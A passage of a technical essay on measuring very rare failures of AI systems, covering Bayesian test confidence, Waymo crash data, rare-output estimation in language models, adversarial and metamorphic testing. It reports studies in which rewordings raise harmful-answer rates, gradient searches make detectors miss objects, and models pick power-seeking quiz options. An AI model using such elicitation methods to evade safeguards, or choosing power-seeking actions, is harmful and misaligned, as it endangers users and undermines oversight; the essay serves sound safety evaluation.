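The assessor can therefore be at least 95.7 percent confident after 1 million demands, whereas the zero-failure rule requires 3 million for 95 percent. (The two percentages differ in meaning. The Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this system, and the other describes how often the test method goes wrong.)

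Before the first test, the assessor was already 90 percent confident that the failure rate was no higher than 10^−7, and so at least that confident that it was no higher than 10^−6. The million tests raised confidence in the 10^−6 bound only from 90 to 95.7 percent. To reach 95 percent, an assessor who started at 80 percent would need 1.7 million tests without a failure, and one who started at 50 percent would need 3.3 million, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires.

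So the result depends heavily on the grounds for the 90 percent figure. Salako and Muhammad list several possible grounds, including earlier tests, the rigour of the development and experience with comparable systems. They recommend formal interviews with experts, which make the prior open to inspection and less prone to bias, although it remains a judgement rather than an objective fact. They also advise assessors to repeat the calculation with other defensible values.

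For system A, 90 percent seems hard to defend. An assessor relying on experience alone would need about 29 comparable detectors, all known to meet 10^−7, to be 95 percent confident that at least nine in ten such detectors do. Confirming this by testing would take 30 million encounters without a failure for each detector. Gleirscher and colleagues, however, reported that no image network yet had an error probability below 2 percent. The method is more convincing for a small change to a system with a long record, or for a simple component whose code reviewers can check.

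### One failure and a coarse record

A failure during the tests lowers the confidence in a conservative Bayesian claim far more than a clean test raises it. In the worked case, the statement about 10^−7 allows for a good system that never fails. If so, a single failure proves that the system is not good, and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The assessor can prevent this by arguing that no real system of this kind fails less often than, say, once in 100 million demands. Even then, one failure in the million demands cuts the confidence from 95.7 percent to about 20 percent.

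The level of detail in failure records also affects how confident an assessor can be. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They compared an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed. Both reach the same confidence as long as there are no failures.

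In their example, the assessors begin with 90 percent confidence that the monitor errs at most about once in nine billion decisions. They also assume that neither kind of failure is rarer than one in 10^15. After about 900 billion correct decisions, they have 95 percent confidence in a certain bound. The monitor then fails once. Restoring the 95 percent confidence takes roughly 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse record and about 10 trillion with the detailed record.

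The coarse record leads to the more optimistic result even though both assessors choose the least favourable prior. The assessor with the detailed record must consider that a good monitor might almost never fail in the way that has just occurred, which would make the failure strong evidence of a bad monitor. The assessor with the coarse record cannot consider this, because the calculation includes only one kind of failure. A cautious method therefore gives a cautious answer only if it uses all the relevant detail. Where that detail is lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and using the lowest.

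The model treats the recorded labels as correct, and its results have not been converted into accident rates, so the numbers only illustrate the effect. Even so, system A's developer should log missed obstacles and false alarms separately, starting on the first day.

They also considered an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. More clean tests raise the guaranteed confidence at first, but after a very long clean run it begins to fall and eventually approaches zero. This is because a run of that length may just mean that conditions were easy throughout. If system A passes 100,000 encounters in one dry summer, another 100,000 passes from the same summer may be stronger evidence that the weather was easy than that the detector is reliable.

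### The case against relying on tests alone

Engineers knew long before modern AI that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose allowed probability of failure is 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies tested at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

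Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers remove bugs one at a time, record how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

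Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. System A fits this description if recordings replace live running. The supply of independent encounters then limits its tests, rather than computing time. System B receives more than 11 queries a second, and Butler and Finelli's warning about the effort of judging each output applies fully to it.

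In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument about software that must be extremely dependable. If a system has run for t hours without failure, an assessor with no useful prior knowledge should give it a probability of about t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. After one year without a severe answer, system B therefore has only about an even chance of getting through a second. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

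The best-known version of the argument, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concerns driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. *Driving to Safety* concludes that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before they put the cars on sale.

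In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2025) is disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of the two 1993 papers. Ladkin also quotes the safety engineer Phil Koopman, who calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated because people have since explored many more limits of such calculations. Most of these limits make the task harder. For example, the mileage figure assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test.

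A system can still be extremely reliable, but a developer needs other evidence as well as representative tests to show it. Methods for estimating rarer failures can provide some, though they rest on further assumptions.

### What a driverless fleet has shown so far

Waymo has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required, although with paying passengers rather than in a test before release. It reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate crash counts below follow from its published rates and reductions.

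| Severity of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The 180 injury crashes are enough to measure the overall injury rate well. Three serious crashes are few, but their rate is so far below the human rate that chance cannot explain the gap. With three failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 7.8 divided by the distance driven, or 0.029 per million miles, which is still about 86 percent below the human rate.

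The evidence for single cities is weaker. Waymo lists 100 percent fewer serious crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time. By the zero-failure rule, Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven 67 million miles without a serious crash, the same rule supports a reduction of about 70 percent.

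The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The equal reduction in airbag crashes supports its answer.

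The IIHS study is a useful check because Waymo did not carry it out. The researchers applied their own rules for which crashes to count and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles studied, so they are not evidence about other companies' cars. Waymo's own comparison leaves out motorways and covers only cities without appreciable snowfall.

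Waymo states that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It doesn't list fatal crashes separately, so the missing figure doesn't mean there were none. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a lower rate, a fleet needs between 214 and 272 million miles without a fatal crash, or between 339 and 431 million with one. Even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would therefore be enough to show a rate below 1.4, but not quite enough to show one below 1.1. The comparison would also use a national average, which includes motorways and country roads. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

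The 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases, and a new release may behave differently from earlier ones. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At five million miles a week, a single release would have to run unchanged for 43 to 54 weeks without a fatal crash before its own miles supported a claim that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

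## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Plain sampling would take about 1.1 billion test answers to confirm that system B meets its limit of 2.7 severe answers per billion queries. A test of affordable size will probably contain no severe answers, so it cannot distinguish a rate of one in ten million from one in ten billion. System B would give a severe answer every ten days at the higher rate and every 27 years at the lower one.

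*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gave this problem its current definition for language models and named it low probability estimation. Given a model, a specified source of inputs and an exact definition of the unwanted output, the task is to estimate the probability of that output when random sampling would almost never produce it. A developer can extrapolate from near misses, sample from a model that fails more often, or break a rare failure into a series of more common steps. All three methods rely on assumptions that a test of ordinary size cannot fully check.

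### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query's elicitation probability is its chance of drawing the unwanted behaviour from the model. A developer who measures this probability for 1,000 queries can see which are most likely to produce that behaviour, even if all 1,000 answers were good. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest query will be in a much larger deployment.

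Measuring a probability of one in a million by repetition would take millions of answers to each query. The researchers mostly avoid this by choosing one specific bad answer in advance. Multiplying the model's probabilities for that answer's tokens gives the chance of the whole answer in a single run. This method leaves out the same bad advice in other wordings, so it can make a query look safer than it is.

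The method then converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score spreads out probabilities that differ by many powers of ten. It has no upper limit, and p approaches 1 as it rises, so an extrapolated score never corresponds to a probability above 100 percent.

A branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. For a broad family of distributions, the growth follows a pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score is above ψ. Under the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line once the scores are high enough:

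log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that only one query in n exceeds, written Q(n), they set the share to 1/n:

−log n = a · Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

In the paper, the last formula has a mistaken minus sign in front of b. The developer converts the forecast score back into a probability by calculating e^(−e^(−Q)).

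Suppose the top 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1 percent reach 10^−4. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.41. Two more tenfold increases lead to the top 0.001 percent, with a score of −1.41 and an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. In terms of powers of ten, each step divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. (The misprinted formula would give 99.6 percent.)

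The worst of 1,000 queries therefore gets a bad answer about once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is once in 60, or 1.7 percent. The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1 percent is a single query. If its elicitation probability were a third as high, the forecast would drop to 0.3 percent, and if it were three times as high, the forecast would rise to 6 percent. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

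The method assumes that the ten riskiest test queries already lie on the straight part of the curve and that the line continues beyond them. Suppose one query in 50,000 gives a dose in grains, an old pharmacists' unit, and system B always misreads it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, and the scores of the other queries would not reveal the problem.

### How often the forecasts were right

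Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude, with computer-generated requests for dangerous information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases, and in 86 percent of cases when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

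The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low in 72 percent. Using only the riskiest queries therefore helps a great deal, but a 95 percent confidence bound should be too low in no more than 5 percent of cases. Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by so much that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

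Those tests mostly used the probability of one prepared answer, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent. Another experiment varied the standing instructions that a company gives a model for its product, and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were also accurate, although choosing an option in a quiz is quite different from acting on it.

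The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test. System B answers 365 million queries a year, 365,000 times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for extrapolations this large, but have not checked because generating the queries would be too expensive.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and a few answers per query give poor estimates of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with published parameters on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each model first answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at every step. The study then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request and used an automatic judge to identify the harmful ones.

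| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on the single try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to five requests when each was tried once, and to about 230 within 10,000 tries each. A tester who tried each request once would have rated it level with Qwen2.5-7B, although the two models differed by ten percentage points in the longer test. All the requests sought harmful help, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The results do show that a refusal is weak evidence of how a model will answer the same request next time.

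Taking 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Let t(x) be the probability that the model under test produces the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. From k answers drawn from the second model, the estimated elicitation probability is

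(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · t(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio t/q is the weight of an answer. Suppose the tested model fails on a query once in 10,000 answers and the second model fails once in ten, always with the same wording. In 1,000 answers, the second model fails about 100 times, and each failure has a weight of 0.001. The weights sum to 0.1, which divided by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the developer sampled 1,000 answers from the tested model instead, they would see no failure about nine times in ten, and they would need a million answers to see 100 failures.

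In practice, the saving is smaller because failures come in many wordings with different weights. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its estimates, and could estimate elicitation probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 answers. They checked their estimates against plain sampling with 10,000 answers. At a probability of 10^−4, a sample of that size contains one failure on average and none 37 percent of the time. The comparison therefore cannot confirm estimates for much rarer failures, such as the method's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

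The estimate is correct on average only if the second model can produce every failure that the tested model can produce. Even then, it can be badly wrong in nearly every run. Suppose half the failures in the last example use a different wording, which the second model produces only once in a million answers. In 999 runs out of 1,000, that wording never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining run, the wording appears once with a weight of 50, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The average over all runs is right, but a developer who did ten runs would probably see ten similar results and trust a figure that is half the true rate. If more wordings were missing, the error could be much larger.

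Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and present a method that checks for it. They adjust the second model step by step to make failures more frequent, and keep it closer to the original whenever a few answers begin to dominate the weights. They estimated probabilities as low as 10^−9 in tests on more than 300 rare events in two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 10^−7 in the settings that were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used to prepare the second model.

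For events that rare in the smaller model, 128 answers per estimate were enough to keep 95 percent of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The study used events whose probability could be established separately, such as certain tokens appearing in the text. A dangerous medical answer is harder to define, and nobody has an independent figure for its probability.

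Importance sampling suits developers better than outside auditors, because the method used by Angell and colleagues requires the model's parameters, which companies seldom share. Yang and colleagues point out that this method also requires initial examples of the failure, which may not exist if the failure has never occurred in testing.

### The same question in other words

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the elicitation probability depends on wording. They had another language model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the estimates often changed by several powers of ten. The request to Phi-4 with an estimate of 5 in a trillion drew a harmful answer about 1.5 times in 1,000 under one rewording.

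Plain sampling confirmed the effect on a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests, and to 61 percent when each request was replaced by its rewording with the highest estimate. The figure rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. These rewordings are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical one has a smaller effect. But many people will ask system B the same thing, and some of them will use the worst version.

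A developer therefore can't test the question about painkillers in one wording and treat the result as the rate for that question. The wordings must come from the operating profile, in the proportions people use them. Angell and colleagues found, however, that estimates from a sample of wordings carry over to others from the same source. They used 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest elicitation probability in the remaining 70 percent, and the predictions were close. They split the requests at random, so nearly every question probably had versions in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new questions.

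### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. It expresses the probability of a rare failure as a product of larger probabilities:

P(failure) = P(score reaches L₁) · P(score reaches L₂, if it reached L₁) · … · P(failure, if the score reached the last level)

Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to 10^−6. For system A, the score could be how late the detector reports an obstacle. The developer simulates 1,000 encounters drawn from the operating profile, keeps the 100 with the latest detections and sets the first level at the earliest detection among them. The program then copies these 100 encounters and varies the copies at random, for example in the light or the person's position, until there are 1,000 again. It rejects any variation in which the detector responds earlier than the current level.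 The variations must also preserve the frequencies of the profile, so that common conditions stay common among the encounters that remain.

After five such rounds, the simulated encounters represent the most difficult 1 in every 100,000. If the detector misses 100 of these 1,000 encounters, the estimated overall miss rate is one in a million. The procedure takes 5,500 simulations. In the ideal case, the estimate has a typical error of about 23 percent, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million encounters to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same encounter resemble each other.

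The method relies on the score rising gradually before every important kind of failure. Suppose the developer of system B uses the ratio of the stated dose to the highest safe dose as the score. Slightly exaggerated doses can lead step by step to greatly exaggerated ones, but a misplaced decimal point makes a correct dose ten times too high in one step. If answers at the early levels don't tend to have misplaced decimal points, splitting can miss this failure completely. The random variations can also get stuck near one kind of failure and never reach another.

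*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts splitting to language models. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so the method varies the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. The score measures how far the unwanted token is behind the leading one, and the event occurs when the unwanted token takes the lead. The method requires assuming a distribution for these numbers, and some of the combinations it tries may not correspond to any real text.

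They used Wu and Hilton's test problems, with models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens from eight sources, such as English words or computer code, and the task was to estimate how often a given token would get the highest score as the model's output. Wu and Hilton had measured the rates, between 10^−9 and 10^−5, by running each model about 4.3 billion times per source, while their estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs. The lowest measured rates are themselves uncertain, because an event with a probability of 10^−9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves an error of roughly 48 percent.

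Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with Wu and Hilton's methods. Two of those methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method takes the internal states from ordinary runs, separates each into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent. It avoids zeros, but its estimates were systematically too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

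Wu and Hilton ranked importance sampling first, but they corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer doesn't know.

### When an estimate that is too high is more useful

The choice between splitting and the recombination method depends on what mistakes cost. Wu and Hilton grade an estimate with the penalty

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Under this rule, the recombination method did better than splitting, because its errors were mostly on the high side. When Parulekar and Liu used a penalty that treats the two directions alike on a logarithmic scale, splitting did better for all three model sizes.

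For severe failures, it makes sense to penalise underestimates more than overestimates. If system B's true rate is ten times its limit, an estimate ten times too low makes it look just acceptable, and the developer releases a system that gives ten severe answers a year. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, an estimate ten times too high leads the developer to add an unnecessary filter or delay the release. A high bias is useful only up to a point, because a method that always returned 100 percent would never underestimate a risk but would fail every system. The developer should measure the bias on failures common enough to count, and allow for the possibility that it grows as failures become rarer.

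Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other checks, not as guarantees. They have not tested whether the results hold for models of modern size.

### Attempts on commercial models

No developer appears to have used any of these methods to estimate and publish the rate of severe failures for a deployed frontier model in real use. Jones and colleagues tested models that were in public use, but with artificial queries.

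In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through the interfaces that paying customers use, to estimate how often the models produce extremely long outputs, which waste computing time. Length is a convenient score because it rises gradually and can be measured without a judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of prompts reached the first level, and a tenth of the prompts that had passed each level reached the next. About a third of the prompts past the last level led to 20,000 tokens or more, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000, and required 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3 percent.

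The prompts were strings of 40 tokens that a program assembled at random from a small model's vocabulary, and few users write anything like them. In tests on other models, changing which small model supplied the vocabulary altered the estimates by up to a factor of about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore state that the figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Their derivation also assumes that a prompt always leads to the same output, but the two commercial models' outputs could vary randomly for the same prompt. The method agreed well with plain sampling in the four cases they checked, but none involved probabilities as low as system B's limit.

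OpenAI forecasts failure rates by replaying real conversations, the approach that Williams and colleagues tested. The inputs are realistic, but the method still counts failures in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At system B's volume, a severe failure at that rate would happen five times a day, more than 1,800 times as often as the limit allows. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about 3 in 100,000, for noticing kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. OpenAI says developers still need a targeted analysis of rarer risks.

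### Using the estimates for system B

Suppose the developer of system B draws 1,000 queries from its logs, measures their elicitation probabilities for severe answers and finds the same line as in the worked case, where the top 0.1 percent reached 10^−4. If the line holds for all rarer queries, the average elicitation probability over the operating profile is about 1.3 in a million. System B would give more than one severe answer a day, nearly 500 times its limit. The developer would have needed about 770,000 queries on average to see the first severe answer by plain sampling.

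This is a strong reason not to release the system. Even if the forecast were ten times too high, the rate would still be almost 50 times the limit. A forecast below the limit deserves less trust. If the line had implied a rate of one in a billion and that forecast were ten times too low, the true rate would be well above the limit. Errors of that size are likely because the forecast depends mostly on queries the test did not contain. In the worked case, more than nine-tenths of the expected failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, and over a quarter come from queries rarer than one in 100,000.

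Importance sampling would improve the measurements behind the line. It counts every wording of a severe answer that the second model can produce, while the shortcut used by Jones and colleagues counts only one. If it reduces the answers needed per query from 10,000 to 500, the developer has to judge 500,000 answers for the 1,000 queries instead of ten million. Splitting is harder to use for system B, because few severe errors have a score that rises gradually.

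All these estimates apply only to queries from the same source as the test queries. A distribution shift can make them wrong by more than the statistical error, as the results on wording and on random prompts suggest. If the developer of system B tests the assistant on queries from English-speaking adults and then sells it to schools, the line fitted to the adults' queries may have the wrong height and slope.

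People who look for failures are a bigger problem. In the forecast, a query with an elicitation probability of 1.7 percent counts as practically harmless because only about ten queries a day are that risky or worse. But if 2,000 people copied one such query, we would expect about 33 severe answers. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's answers. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability is still useful, because it indicates how effective a query someone could find by patiently trying many from the same source. Someone who learns from each attempt could find a more effective one.

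A faulty judge can ruin the estimate even if the queries are right. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000. Plain sampling would then give a rate of at least about 10^−5, more than 3,600 times system B's limit, however many answers the developer collected. Importance sampling has the same problem, because it also estimates how often the judge flags the tested model's answers, including the harmless ones. People can remove false alarms by checking the flagged answers, starting with those with the largest weights. But this check misses severe answers that the judge passed as harmless, which make the estimates from all three methods too low.

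Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. The developer of system B could measure elicitation probabilities for a fresh sample of queries each day and watch the highest ones. This might reveal a new group of users or a spreading risky query before the first severe answer, if it is common enough to enter the sample.

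## Searching for failures on purpose

Random tests and forecasts estimate how often a system fails. To find specific failures, a developer should look where they are most likely. Suppose system B states a lethal dose in one of every 100 questions that give a child's weight in pounds, and one query in 100,000 is such a question. In a random sample, this fault appears about once in ten million queries. A tester who asks only such questions can expect to see it about once in every 100.

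The tester chose the questions, so the 1 percent failure rate does not describe ordinary use. Weighting that rate by how often users ask such questions gives about 36 failures a year, far above the limit of one severe answer a year. A search can therefore show that a system is not good enough, but it can't show that one is, because the faults the search missed add an unknown amount to the failure rate.

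### Following the gradient

For images and sound, the most efficient searches use the gradient, which lists how much the model's output would change if each input value rose slightly. A program starts with a picture of a person on the track and calculates the gradient of system A's obstacle score. It then changes every colour value by one level in whichever direction lowers the score, and repeats this until the detector misses the person or the total change reaches a set limit. With a sound recording, it changes the air-pressure measurements in the same way.

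If all 6,220,800 values of a high-definition frame had equal influence, the program's first step would move the score about 2,500 times as far as a typical random step of the same size. This factor is the square root of the number of values. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) used a gradient search to make a traffic-sign model report stop signs that were not there. The search succeeded with 25.8 percent of the pictures.

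Such a search finds only errors close to the starting picture. It cannot turn a clear day into a foggy one, because fog changes the picture far more than the limit allows. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, warn that developers who concentrate on adversarial examples may overlook failures on difficult but ordinary inputs. The search can also miss errors within the limit, for instance when the gradient is close to zero around the starting picture. Only a proof can rule out such errors, and some proof programs return a counterexample when they find one. A camera may never produce the pattern the search found, so Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether it could occur in the operating domain.

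### Changes with a known effect on the answer

The developer has to identify which inputs cause failures, but nobody can label millions of new inputs by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for labels by checking a known relation between the system's answers to two related inputs. If the developer adds rain to a picture of a person on the track, system A should still detect the person. *TigAug* (2025), a study of traffic-light detection, uses relations like this for weather and camera effects. It also uses relations in which the answer should change. For example, if a program recolours a red light green, the detector should report green. For system B, rewording a question about a dose should not change the dose in the answer. A developer can define such a relation once and then apply it to any number of inputs (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*).

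*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the results of 561,267 of these tests on GPT-4 and two other language models, using 36 relations. The answers broke the relation in 18 percent of the tests. The researchers checked 967 of these cases by hand and judged 62 percent to be real faults. The most common false alarms came from changes that altered the question too much or too little. In one false alarm, a program that adds spelling mistakes had turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and the model failed to name the city.

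Metamorphic testing misses errors that the model makes consistently. In about 27 percent of all the tests, or a third of those that passed, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong. If system B states the same lethal dose however people word the question, it passes the test. A test can also fail because the original answer was wrong and the changed one is right. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) counts every changed decision of an image network as a failure, so its failure counts measure instability rather than error.

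Testers can use earlier results to decide which changes to try next. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compared this kind of guided search with random search on two models that process both pictures and text. The guided search found more failures, and a few changes to a picture were enough to cause them.

### Known defects and combinations of conditions

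Sahu and Carlan borrow a method from ordinary software testing in which the developer works through kinds of defect one at a time. For each kind, such as poor performance in weather that the test pictures lack, the developer measures whether the test data would reveal it. If not, the developer adds suitable pictures and checks whether the model does worse on them. If it does, the new pictures are useful tests.

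They tried this on a stop-sign detector and on a model that marks the railway track in pictures taken from trains and trams. The track model's score is the overlap between the marked and correct areas divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the kinds of object.

| Model and measure | Original test pictures | Addition | Result with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | 3.3% | Artificial snow | 32.6% |
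| Stop signs, share missed | 3.3% | Pictures made to activate new combinations of the network's units | 98.3% |
| Track, overlap | 57.7% | Artificial fog | 43.9% |
| Track, overlap | 57.9% | Random sensor noise | under 5% |

The snow and fog results are good reasons to photograph real snow and fog, which may affect the models differently. The 98.3 percent figure is harder to interpret, because pictures made to activate unusual combinations of units may not look like anything on a road. The method also finds only the kinds of defect that somebody has thought to list.

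Some failures happen only when two conditions occur together, such as low sun and wet rails. Suppose system A's developer lists ten conditions with three possible values each. There are 59,049 complete combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and 15 well-chosen scenes can include every pair. Testing these scenes would reveal any fault that always appears with a particular pair. The scenes contain at most 1,800 of the 3,240 combinations of three values, so they could easily miss a failure that requires low sun, wet rails and dark clothing.

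The track pictures contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this figure did not measure coverage of fog. Sahu and Carlan add that a single picture is enough for a combination to count as covered. A detector that misses half of all people in low sun on wet rails has an even chance of passing a test with only one picture of a person in those conditions.

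### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

The share of pairs that the tests include is one coverage measure. Researchers have also proposed measures based on what happens inside the network. The simplest, neuron coverage, is the share of the network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from testing ordinary software, where a line of code that no test has run may contain an undiscovered bug.

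In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. With a low threshold, 5,000 texts that BERT classified correctly activated all of its units, so coverage could not rise any further. With a high threshold, they activated 83 percent. Most of the measures rose when the researchers added texts with small alterations that caused errors, but they rose almost as much when similar alterations caused no errors. The difference averaged 0.32 percent, so the measures were responding to new inputs and hardly at all to errors. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of failures found by less than 5 percent.

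Coverage was a better guide to variety. In 26 of 33 configurations it reflected how varied the texts were, and in 30 it reflected how many categories they came from.

Kim and colleagues examined a more elaborate measure, based on how the outputs of units vary together. Its value changed by up to 10.42 percent when they fed a network the same pictures in a different order. They also argue that coverage differs from the ability to find faults, because a test set of extreme cases can find many faults while covering little of the network's ordinary behaviour. High coverage is not evidence of a low failure rate, but if coverage of the conditions listed for system A is low, the developer can use the gaps to decide what to test next.

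### Red-teaming a text assistant

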